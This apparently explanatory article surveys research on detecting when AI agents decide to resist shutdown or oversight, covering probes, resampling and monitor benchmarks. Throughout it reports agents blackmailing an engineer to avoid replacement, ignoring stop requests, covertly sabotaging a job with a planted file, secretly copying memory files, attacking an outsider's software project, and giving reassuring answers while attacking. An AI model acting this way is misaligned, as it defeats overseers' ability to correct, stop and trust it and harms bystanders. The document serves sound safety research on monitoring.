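# Detecting the decision point for resistance in long AI agent runs

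## Resistance in long agent runs and the monitors that watch for it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a file editor or an email client, reads what the tool returns, and repeats. Companies now let agents go through dozens or hundreds of these turns without a person checking each one. In safety tests, some agents have sabotaged work they objected to, saved copies of their memory files before a shutdown, and blackmailed the engineer who was about to replace them. Resistance is any act by which an agent opposes its own shutdown, replacement, correction or oversight.

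A monitor is a program that watches the agent and raises an alarm if it detects signs of resistance. Many monitors read only the text that the agent produces. Others read the numbers inside the model as it writes, to try to detect resistance before it appears in the text.

### Tokens, steps and runs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To turn the model into an agent, engineers wrap it in software, called the harness, that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Each time the harness calls the model, it sends the whole conversation so far. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes this for an agent that has to read a configuration file and write a status report. The model's input contains the operator's rules and the tool definitions, then the task, then messages from a fellow agent, the model's own earlier replies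 and tool calls, and every tool result. The model then writes a reply or a tool call, and some models write private reasoning first.

A step is one turn of reasoning, tool call and result. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last step. Researchers also call a run an episode, a trajectory or a rollout.

An agent writes out each tool call, such as one that sends an email, token by token before the harness executes it. What it reads stays in its input at least until the harness trims the conversation, so bad news from step 22 can still affect what it writes at step 33.

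### Activations and the linear probe

To produce a token, the model passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list a little. The list at a given layer for a given token is called an activation. Each layer can use information from all the earlier tokens, so a single activation may carry information about the whole conversation, possibly including things the model has not put into words.

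A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score. The basic linear version has the formula

score = sigmoid(w · h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples labeled harmful or harmless and adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the scores separate the two groups.

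De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, use this form on 32-layer models after rescaling h. Their simplest probes read activations that the model computes anyway, so they need no second pass. This is much of their appeal, since a long run has tens of thousands of tokens to score.

A probe's score depends on how the researcher weighted the training examples, so a score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of harm. In Raghav's study, a colleague pressured the agents to leak a secret. Only 66 of the 2,976 scored calls in one model's main development set leaked it, but training gave the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. Scores from such a probe can rank calls from less to more worrying, but someone still has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

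Raghav's main probe reads the last token of the input, so it produces a score before the model writes anything in that call. A probe can also score every token of the reasoning that follows. Either way, the monitor needs access to the model's internals, so the model must have public weights or its developer must cooperate.

### Shutdown and replacement tests

The best-known test of resistance appears in Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to the passage of the report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the model often threatened to expose the affair unless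 the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study tested similar scenarios on models from across the industry and added others that involved corporate espionage and murder. In the blackmail scenario, the agent learns of its replacement and finds its leverage by reading email, and it can act on both just by sending a message. This timing is useful for building a monitor because the agent has nothing to resist until it reads about the replacement. A probe for resistance that fires earlier is detecting something else.

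Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a blackmail rate of zero on this test, where Opus 4's rate was as high as 96%. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the same work, traces the old behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tool use. It also discloses that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like the test, which makes their low rates weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training.

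Models may also recognise the test. Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was in a test, according to a system card passage reproduced by Willison (2025). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, and until someone provides that estimate, good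 behaviour in a staged shutdown is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real one.

Simpler tests check whether an agent stops when told to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count against widespread resistance.

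The largest recent test found similar results for most models, with some sharp exceptions. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recorded agent run, cuts it off at a chosen point, inserts a shutdown request and records what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its operator. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

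The averages obscure much of the variation in the results. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results with and without the signature check. Its last column covers a reverse test, in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result and the correct response was to continue the task.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
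|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests were unsigned, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but it also ignored nearly all the fakes, which looks more like caution about who was asking than a wish to keep running. On Terminal-Bench 2, doubt about the request was the most common stated reason for not stopping, at 39% of cases, while another 22% put the task first. In the developer sessions, however, 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that it was valid.

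In the trials without a signature check, the agent neither stopped nor refused in 77% of the non-compliant responses, and just kept working. This looks very little like blackmail, so a monitor that waits for hostile reasoning could miss most of these failures. Almost nothing leads up to them either, because the trial measures the reply to the request itself. On the coding tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the conversation to 1.2% late, but on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked near the middle, so the risk does not always grow with the length of the run.

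Researchers who look for longer plots do find them. Lynch and colleagues placed each agent in a fictional AI lab that was about to run an experiment the agent had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one of those runs, it read the team's old messages and reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail because the team would restart it. It then searched the code, found that the job would load a cached file without checking it, planted a file of zeros for the job to load, waited for the job to finish and reported success. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and it did so once.

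Lynch and colleagues also describe a case closer to self-preservation. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When the operator began winding it down, it wrote, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public site and, after the operator told it to take the copy down, made a secret one. The researchers found these scenarios by searching for failures and adjusting the scenarios to particular models, so the cases establish that such runs happen but give little indication of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

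As a result, people building monitors have few examples of resistance to work with. Earlier Claude models blackmailed readily but their successors do not, and outsiders cannot read the activations of either. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, may be the most plentiful source. It failed to stop in 11.7% of 3,000 trials, or about 350 times, although many of those failures reflect suspicion of the request. Researchers have mostly trained probes on related behaviour instead, such as the sabotage and deception in *Telling FIBS* (2026).

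### Three jobs for a monitor

De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often group together as monitoring. Their experiments concern a failure more mundane than resistance, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. But the distinction applies to any failure with an onset, meaning a first token at which an annotator can say the failure has begun.

A monitor can judge an agent's whole run after it ends, which is useful for audits and for deciding which transcripts a person should read. Two other tasks take place during the run. Detection means identifying a harmful act that is already under way, while early warning means predicting that one is about to begin. An alarm counts as a warning only if it comes before the onset of the act, and the time between the first alarm and the onset is the lead time.

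A monitor can classify finished runs very accurately and still fire too late to be useful. In the loop experiments, every looping response ran to the maximum length, so a rule based only on length classified the finished responses almost perfectly, but it fired only at the final token. A probe that recognises a blackmail threat only after the model has written it has the same weakness, and a test on finished runs would not reveal it.

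Only early warning leaves time to prevent the act, because a detector can't detect it until it has started. This difference is slightly less sharp for agents than for loops. If the harness can hold back a tool call, an alarm raised while the agent is writing a threatening email may still stop the email from being sent. But the response must be very fast, and it doesn't help when the act takes several tool calls and some have already run.

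Suppose a hypothetical run has 60 steps of 500 tokens each. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, each step takes 10 seconds and the whole run takes 10 minutes, not counting tool time.

| What happens | Where | Tokens from the start | Seconds from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads that another system will replace it | step 22 | 10,500 to 11,000 | 210 to 220 |
| Its reasoning first weighs a threat | step 30, token 200 | 14,700 | 294 |
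| It emits the tool call that sends a blackmail email | end of step 33 | 16,500 | 330 |
| The run ends | end of step 60 | 30,000 | 600 |

A monitor that evaluates finished runs produces its result four and a half minutes after the email is sent. A detector that fires on the first words of the email leaves as much time as it takes to write the rest, about two seconds for a 100-token message. An alarm at token 200 of step 30 comes 1,800 tokens, or 36 seconds, before the email is sent.

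An alarm at the end of step 22 would give 110 seconds of warning. But at that point the agent has only read some bad news, and many agents that read the same news carry on with their work, so a monitor that fired there would interrupt many harmless runs. It is not obvious which of these moments is when the agent decides, and a monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on which one is treated as the decision.

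## Marking where the decision falls in a run

Judging whether an alarm came early requires a reference point, and a harmful run has five candidates. The triggering information is what gives the agent a motive or a means, such as the email about its replacement. The first stated intent is the first passage of reasoning that raises the harmful act as an option. The decision point is the earliest point from which nearly all resampled continuations end in the act. Resampling means restarting the model from the same point many times, so that its ordinary randomness produces different endings. The onset, as before, is where an annotator judges that the act has begun. The point of no return is the last moment at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

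In the 60-step blackmail example they fall as follows. The place of the decision point comes from invented resampling results, given further down.

| Moment | Where in the run | Seconds from the start | Seconds before the email is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering information | end of step 22 | 220 | 110 |
| First stated intent | step 30, token 200 | 294 | 36 |
| Decision point | end of step 31 | 310 | 20 |
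| Onset | step 33, token 400 | 328 | 2 |
| Point of no return | end of step 33 | 330 | 0 |

Real runs may not follow this order. An agent may never state an intent, or may state one only after the outcome is nearly fixed.

The onset depends on what the annotator counts as part of the act, even though it looks like the most objective of the five. Suppose the agent spends step 32 searching the mailbox for proof of the affair. An annotator who treats that search as the start of the blackmail moves the onset from 328 seconds back to 310. An alarm at 315 seconds then counts as a late detection instead of an early warning, although the agent and the monitor behaved exactly the same. *Telling FIBS*, the study of sabotage and deception probes, also relies on onset labels, so its timing results could shift in the same way.

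The point of no return depends mostly on the systems around the agent. If the mail server holds outgoing messages for a minute and an operator can cancel them, the point of no return moves to 390 seconds, while the onset does not change. The point of no return can also come well before any damage. In Gemini's covert sabotage run, stopping the agent would not have saved the job once the file of zeros was in place.

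### Resampling from successive points

Only the decision point takes an experiment to find. The procedure is simple, though expensive:

1. Record the run so that it can restart from any step. This means saving the whole conversation and the state of every file, mailbox or other system that the agent can change. Where the real tools cannot rewind, a simulator has to stand in for them.
2. Choose where to cut. A first pass might cut every few steps, and a second pass can cut between sentences wherever the results change most.
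3. From each cut, let the agent continue many times at its original sampling settings, until it commits the act or the run ends.
4. Have a person or a judge model label each ending as harmful or harmless.
5. Plot the share of harmful endings against the position of the cut.
6. Look for a jump larger than the sampling error. The decision point is the first cut from which the share stays above a level fixed in advance, such as 90%.

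Here are invented results for the example run, with 100 continuations from each cut. The 95% margin of error for a share p from n continuations is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Cut at the end of | Continuations that end in blackmail | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| step 21 | 3 of 100 | ±3.3 |
| step 22 | 4 of 100 | ±3.8 |
| step 26 | 6 of 100 | ±4.7 |
| step 29 | 9 of 100 | ±5.6 |
| step 30 | 41 of 100 | ±9.6 |
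| step 31 | 93 of 100 | ±5.0 |
| step 32 | 97 of 100 | ±3.3 |

The formula is crude near 0 and 100. For 0 of 100 it gives no margin, although the true share could still be about 3%. But it is good enough to separate the jumps from the noise. The rise from 4 to 6 could easily be chance. The rise from 41 to 93 is 52 points with a margin of about 11, so something in step 31 changed the outcome.

Under the 90% rule, the decision point is the end of step 31, although the margin of error extends below the threshold, to 88%. With 400 continuations, the same share would have a margin of 2.5 points, and the whole range would be above 90%. The agent considers a threat in step 30 but has not yet decided to make it, since 59 of the 100 continuations from the end of that step drop the idea.

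The share rises only from 3 to 4 after the agent reads the email about the replacement. The email could still matter, because the continuations from step 21 go on to open it, so their share already includes its effect. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to remove the email from the mailbox and resample.

These shares also limit what an early alarm can achieve. All 100 continuations from the end of step 22 begin with the same text, so the model's activations at that point are identical. A probe that fires there fires in all 100, and 96 of those alarms interrupt harmless work. No improvement to the probe can fix this, because the 4 and the 96 differ only through random sampling after that point. A probe can still rank runs whose earlier text differs, some of which may carry a much higher risk at the same stage.

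The main drawback of resampling is how much text the model must generate. Cutting the run before each of its 60 steps and generating 100 full continuations each time would take 91.5 million tokens, about 3,000 times the length of the run itself. The seven cuts in the table take 11.5 million. Neither figure counts the earlier text that the model must reread at each restart. Resampling is therefore far too slow to serve as a monitor, but it can label runs for training or testing one.

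Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied a finer version of the procedure to GPT-3.5. They cut each answer at every token, tried up to ten alternative next tokens that had at least a 5% probability, and drew 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers. The analysis took about a million tokens, or $2, per answer. To find jumps, they measured how far the mix of final answers had moved from the mix at the start, then fitted straight lines to the resulting curve, with and without breaks. They accepted a break when the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than nine.

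The share of answers with at least one break ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on joining the last letters of names, with 43% on a broad knowledge test and 27% on school maths problems. In one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until token 34, when the model wrote a wrong name. Nearly every continuation after that ended with the wrong name. In most answers without a break, one outcome stayed highly likely throughout.

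Some of the breaks fell where an annotator who marks decisions by reading the text would miss them. In a maths problem, one came at an opening bracket that introduced an inessential remark. A break also differs from a decision point. The rise from 9 to 41 in the invented example would count as a break, but most continuations after it are still harmless.

These were short question-and-answer tasks on an old model, with no tools and nothing to resist. They show that sharp forks happen in generated text, but provide little evidence of how often one occurs as an agent shifts toward sabotage. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden activations might predict forks without resampling, which is close to what builders of early-warning probes hope for.

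### Stated reasons and the act

Resampling has also been the best way to check the shortcut of marking the decision at the sentence where the agent gives its reason. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues ran this check on blackmail in *Thought Branches* (2025). The paper extends *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and others, 2025), which used resampling to study which steps of a model's reasoning matter. Macar and colleagues adapted Anthropic's replacement scenario, collected 20 blackmail responses from each of four open-weight reasoning models, and drew 100 continuations for every sentence of the reasoning. A judge model sorted the endings into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

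For their simplest measure, the researchers removed a sentence, let the model write something with a different meaning in its place, and compared the endings with and without the original. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. But a model often returns to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of all the remaining text, counted the attempts, and compared the endings again.

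Self-preservation sentences, such as a statement that the model's survival comes before other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the endings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a two-way outcome that starts at 50%, that is a shift of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to say that his affair will come out, had a larger effect.

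This suggests that talk of survival is a poor sign of the decision for a monitor to use, and that a concrete plan is a better one. But Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive. Their method tests sentences, so it could miss a drive toward self-preservation that is present in a model's activations but seldom put into words. The scenario also presents every email in a single prompt, and the model reasons and replies once, so it has all the triggering information before its first sentence of reasoning. If blackmail is already likely at that point, no later sentence can make it much more likely.

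They also found that how an experimenter changes the reasoning matters. When they inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, blackmail rates barely changed, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced on resampling sometimes eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tests a suspected decision point by typing in a contrary thought may therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the decision had already been made.

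In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The tests gave agents open internet access and ran with some safety filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which was assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an uninvolved person's software project. The model attacked in pursuit of its assigned task, so the incident is evidence about how agents come to cause harm and only indirectly about resistance to shutdown.

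Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from a single late point, just before the model submitted the code. Long runs outgrow the model's input limit, so the harness periodically replaces the older conversation with a summary. The AISI researchers took one of these summaries, removed wording that called real people simulated, and added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real outsider. They generated 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, each up to 50 turns long, with a simulator in place of the real internet. A continuation counted as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared one.

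| Condition | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in every observed sample |
| 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

With 25 samples per condition, a result of 25 of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 86%, and 3 of 25 with a true rate from roughly 3% to 31%. The difference between the condition with facts about the target and the one with a direct order is still very large. The other models varied widely. Across the ten models in the analysis, 42% of continuations kept up the attack, but none of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

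A single cut can only bound the decision point. Nearly every continuation from AISI's cut ended in an attack, so the decision had been made by then. The onset had also passed, because the summary records an earlier hostile action against the maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran separate replays from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Under a rule that places the decision where 90% of replays lead to an attack, Anthropic's starting point would fall slightly before it. Finding the jump in attack rate would take a series of cuts through the earlier steps.

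The replays are more informative about stated reasons. The AISI researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the target. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. An overseer who asked the same question could therefore have got a reassuring answer shortly before the model attacked.

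When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated a question about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 attacks with 16 clarifications, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. But a judge model found that the tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. This suggests that the model's stated belief shifted to support a decision it had already made, so marking the decision where the agent declares its target fake would put the mark too late.

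Many attacks included no statement to mark. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking continuations contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

### Labels from people and judge models

Because resampling takes so much compute, most datasets rely on someone reading the run and choosing a step. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test timing. Each of its 1,139 runs has two marked turns. The earliest-signal turn contains the first visible sign of risk, such as a notice that certain files are critical. The trigger turn is the one where continuing would lead to irreversible harm, for example when a command would delete those files without confirmation. The best time to intervene is from the earliest-signal turn up to, but not including, the trigger turn.

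Sixteen language models served as monitors, reading each run turn by turn and choosing whether to continue or interrupt. The first interruption ended the test. GPT-4o did best, with 40.74% of its interventions counted as perfect, compared with an average of 28.22%. A perfect intervention also had to name the correct risk type out of 13, so the score measures both timing and diagnosis. GPT-4o's timing was neither early nor late in 68.22% of its results, compared with 73.22% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model. On average, the sixteen monitors interrupted too early in 46.61% of runs and too late in only 0.44%.

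These figures are hard to apply to real agents because of how the data was made. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, wrote the runs under instructions to put efficiency before safety and to move from normal work through a warning sign to a trigger, so every run has a built-in window for intervention. GPT-4o, which scored highest at finding these windows, was also their main annotator. Helping to write the labels did not guarantee a high score, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second annotator, scored only 23.79%. Human reviewers also agreed with 90.4% of the labels. Still, it would be safer to test monitors on labels that none of them had helped to write.

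Under the window scheme, an alarm can also score well when it would be premature by the resampling measure. In the 60-step example, an annotator could reasonably mark the replacement email at step 22 as the earliest signal. An alarm there would count as perfectly timed, even though only 4 of 100 continuations from that point end in blackmail. Such an early alarm may be acceptable for a batch deletion, because a warning label on a file is a good reason to pause and ask, but a replacement notice is a much weaker reason.

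*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) marks risky steps instead of windows. Its 596 runs average 24 steps, and 430 of them contain failures that arise without any outside attack, such as paying someone without confirming the account or reporting success after a tool has failed. The researchers made most of these risky runs by inserting one to three failures at chosen steps in a safe run and having a model rewrite the rest to fit. The dataset has 978 risky steps in total. None of the failures are resistance, and the task is to audit completed runs.

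The models were much better at judging whether a run was risky than at finding the risky steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 on the yes-or-no question. When the models had to find the risky steps and name the right one of twelve failure types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.07 on F1 and no model reached 37. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed steps and steps wrongly flagged.

Even that task counts a predicted step as correct if it is within three steps of the label. In the blackmail example, the agent first mentions a threat three steps before it sends the email. A monitor would get the same credit for flagging either step, though flagging the first mention leaves 36 seconds to act and flagging the email leaves none. That tolerance is reasonable for an audit, but a test of early warning needs labels at the level of the token, or at least the step.

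Human agreement was moderate too. Three annotators voted to accept or reject 1,147 candidate runs, and all three agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.54. The researchers kept only runs that all three accepted, which makes the labels cleaner but probably removes many of the ambiguous cases that a deployed monitor would face. The annotators voted on whole runs, so their votes do not measure how closely three people would agree on the exact step where a failure began.

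### Runs with no single decision point

The chance that an agent resists may climb gradually during a run rather than jump at a single decision point. Macar and colleagues saw a gradual climb in a different setting. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it, and kept 40 cases in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then put increasingly long portions of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations for each portion.

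The share that ended in the wrong answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the rise. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. If a replacement notice affects an agent in the same way, there may be no moment when a probe could detect the decision. Nobody has shown that a notice has this effect, and the evidence from hints concerns exam questions.

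Selecting only runs that ended in blackmail also guarantees some climb. In those runs, the share must reach 100% by the time the email goes out, whatever happened before. Across all runs, harmful and harmless, the share does not tend to rise, because the share at any point is the average of the shares that can follow it. Researchers who resample only the harmful runs will always see an upward curve, so they should resample harmless runs too before treating the curve as evidence of growing intent.

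Long acts add another complication because they consist of several smaller acts. AISI ran a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios in which models tended to move through five stages, from investigating an outsider to attempting to deliver malicious code. All eight models often reached the first stage. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. A curve for the last stage could stay low while the curve for an earlier stage, such as creating a fake identity, was already near its peak.

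The share also depends on how hard the act is. When Mythos 5 stopped short in those scenarios, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Resampling would count both kinds of run as harmless, but removing the obstacles would turn many of Mythos 5's runs into attacks. Someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to do should therefore label blocked attempts separately from runs in which the agent chose not to try.

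Reporting where the share first passes several levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, is better than reporting a single decision point. In the invented run, the share passes 10% during step 30 and both 50% and 90% during step 31, so the outcome is uncertain for less than 20 seconds. In another run, it might pass 10% at step 24, 50% at step 29 and 90% at step 32. An alarm at step 27 of that run would come five steps before the 90% decision point, when most continuations were still harmless. Whether it was a good alarm depends on how bad a needless interruption is compared with the harm.

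## Scoring tokens, steps and whole runs

A linear probe scores every token, so it produces 30,000 scores for the 60-step blackmail example. An alarm compares one number with a threshold. The rule that combines the token scores into that number, called aggregation, affects what a monitor can detect and how soon it can react.

Scoring every token allows the fastest alarm, as soon as the agent's reasoning first weighs a threat in step 30. But *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) followed probe scores through models' reasoning and found that a single token's score was too unstable to monitor, while maximums and averages behaved much alike over time. Training is also awkward because a researcher usually has one label for a whole response or run, and copying it to every token marks many ordinary tokens as harmful.

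Scoring each step suits agents because the harness can hold a tool call until the step's score arrives. Step 30 ends at 300 seconds, so the score comes six seconds after the first mention of a threat and 30 seconds before the email is sent. The delay matters more if the agent thinks of the threat and sends it within one step, because the score then arrives only with the finished tool call.

A whole-run score needs just one label per run and can use evidence from anywhere in the run. But it comes too late to stop the email, and a short harmful passage affects the score less as the run gets longer.

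The choice of tokens matters even when scoring whole steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tried to find the step at which an agent's task went wrong. On one dataset with Qwen3.5-9B, averaging the activations over each step's tokens found the right step in 39.15% of cases, compared with 29.10% for the last token alone. On another dataset, both methods scored 21.01%. The paper's explanation is that a step's last token mostly reflects what comes next. That is a drawback when looking for a past mistake, but it could help with early warning, which requires predicting what comes next. The experiment did not test early warning, and it studied failed tasks rather than resistance.

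### The aggregation rules

Let zₜ = w · hₜ + b be the probe's raw total at token t, and sₜ = sigmoid(zₜ) its score. For n tokens, the common rules are:

| Rule | Formula | What the monitor stores as the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sₜ | a running total and a count |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ | the largest score so far |
| Last token | sₙ | nothing |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of T consecutive scores | the last T scores and the largest average so far |
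| Softmax-weighted | Σ aₜzₜ, with aₜ = e^(zₜ/φ) / Σ e^(zⱼ/φ) | two running sums |
| Attention-weighted | Σ aₜ(v · hₜ), with aₜ = e^(q · hₜ) / Σ e^(q · hⱼ) | two running sums |
| Exponential moving average | mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ | the current average |

The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Its result is close to the maximum when φ is small and close to the mean when φ is large. The attention rule learns separate lists of weights for how much a token counts (q) and what it contributes (v). Both rules produce a raw total, which still has to go through the sigmoid.

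Now suppose that every token in the example run scores 0.10, except for 40 tokens in step 30, starting at token 200, that score 0.90. The two means are

step 30: (460 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.90) / 500 = 0.164

whole run: (29,960 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.90) / 30,000 = 0.101.

The next table compares all the rules. Its last column replaces the 40-token passage with a single stray token that scores 0.90.

| Rule | Step 30 | Whole run | Whole run with one stray token |
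|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.164 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum of 40-token rolling means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attention-weighted, high-scoring tokens count 11.5 times as much | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The maximum gives the same score to a sustained passage about blackmail and to one odd token. The rolling mean separates them clearly, scoring the passage 0.90 and the token 0.12, and so does the moving average. The whole-run mean barely changes in either case, and the softmax and attention rules lose most of their signal when they are applied to the whole run.

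The rules also differ in speed. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum fires on the first high-scoring token. After k such tokens, the moving average is 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.95^k, which passes 0.5 after 14 tokens, or 0.28 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The rolling mean needs 21 tokens, or 0.42 seconds. A running mean that restarts with each step peaks at 0.23 and never fires. These delays are short compared with the 36 seconds left in the example, but they would matter for an agent that writes its threat directly into the email.

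All seven rules can run while the model is generating text. Attention looks like an exception, because each new token changes the weight of every earlier one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give an update that avoids the recalculation:

new average = old average + β × (new value − old average).

Here β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The monitor can run live, discarding old activations and keeping only the average and the total weight, but a whole-run average responds slowly late in a run. By token 14,700, a token of typical weight moves it by only 1/14,700 of the difference between that token and the current average. Restarting the average at each step fixes this but discards information from earlier steps.

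### Two starting points from 2025

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used the simplest approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they scored every token and averaged the scores. A researcher can also display the token scores as a heat map over the text and look for the passage that raised the average. Later monitors also average token scores. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which studies models that game their tests, averages the scores over the reasoning and then over several layers, and makes one decision per response at a threshold of 0.5.

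McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared every rule in the table except the moving average. They built probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The stakes are a property of the situation, so they can be high even when the model behaves well. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets.

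The attention, softmax and mean rules did best and performed similarly, while the last-token rule did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few particular words are enough to classify those dialogues. The mean was strongest when training data was scarce, which favours it for detecting resistance, where examples are few.

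The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the test sets. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when performance is weak at the strict thresholds that a monitor of long runs would need.

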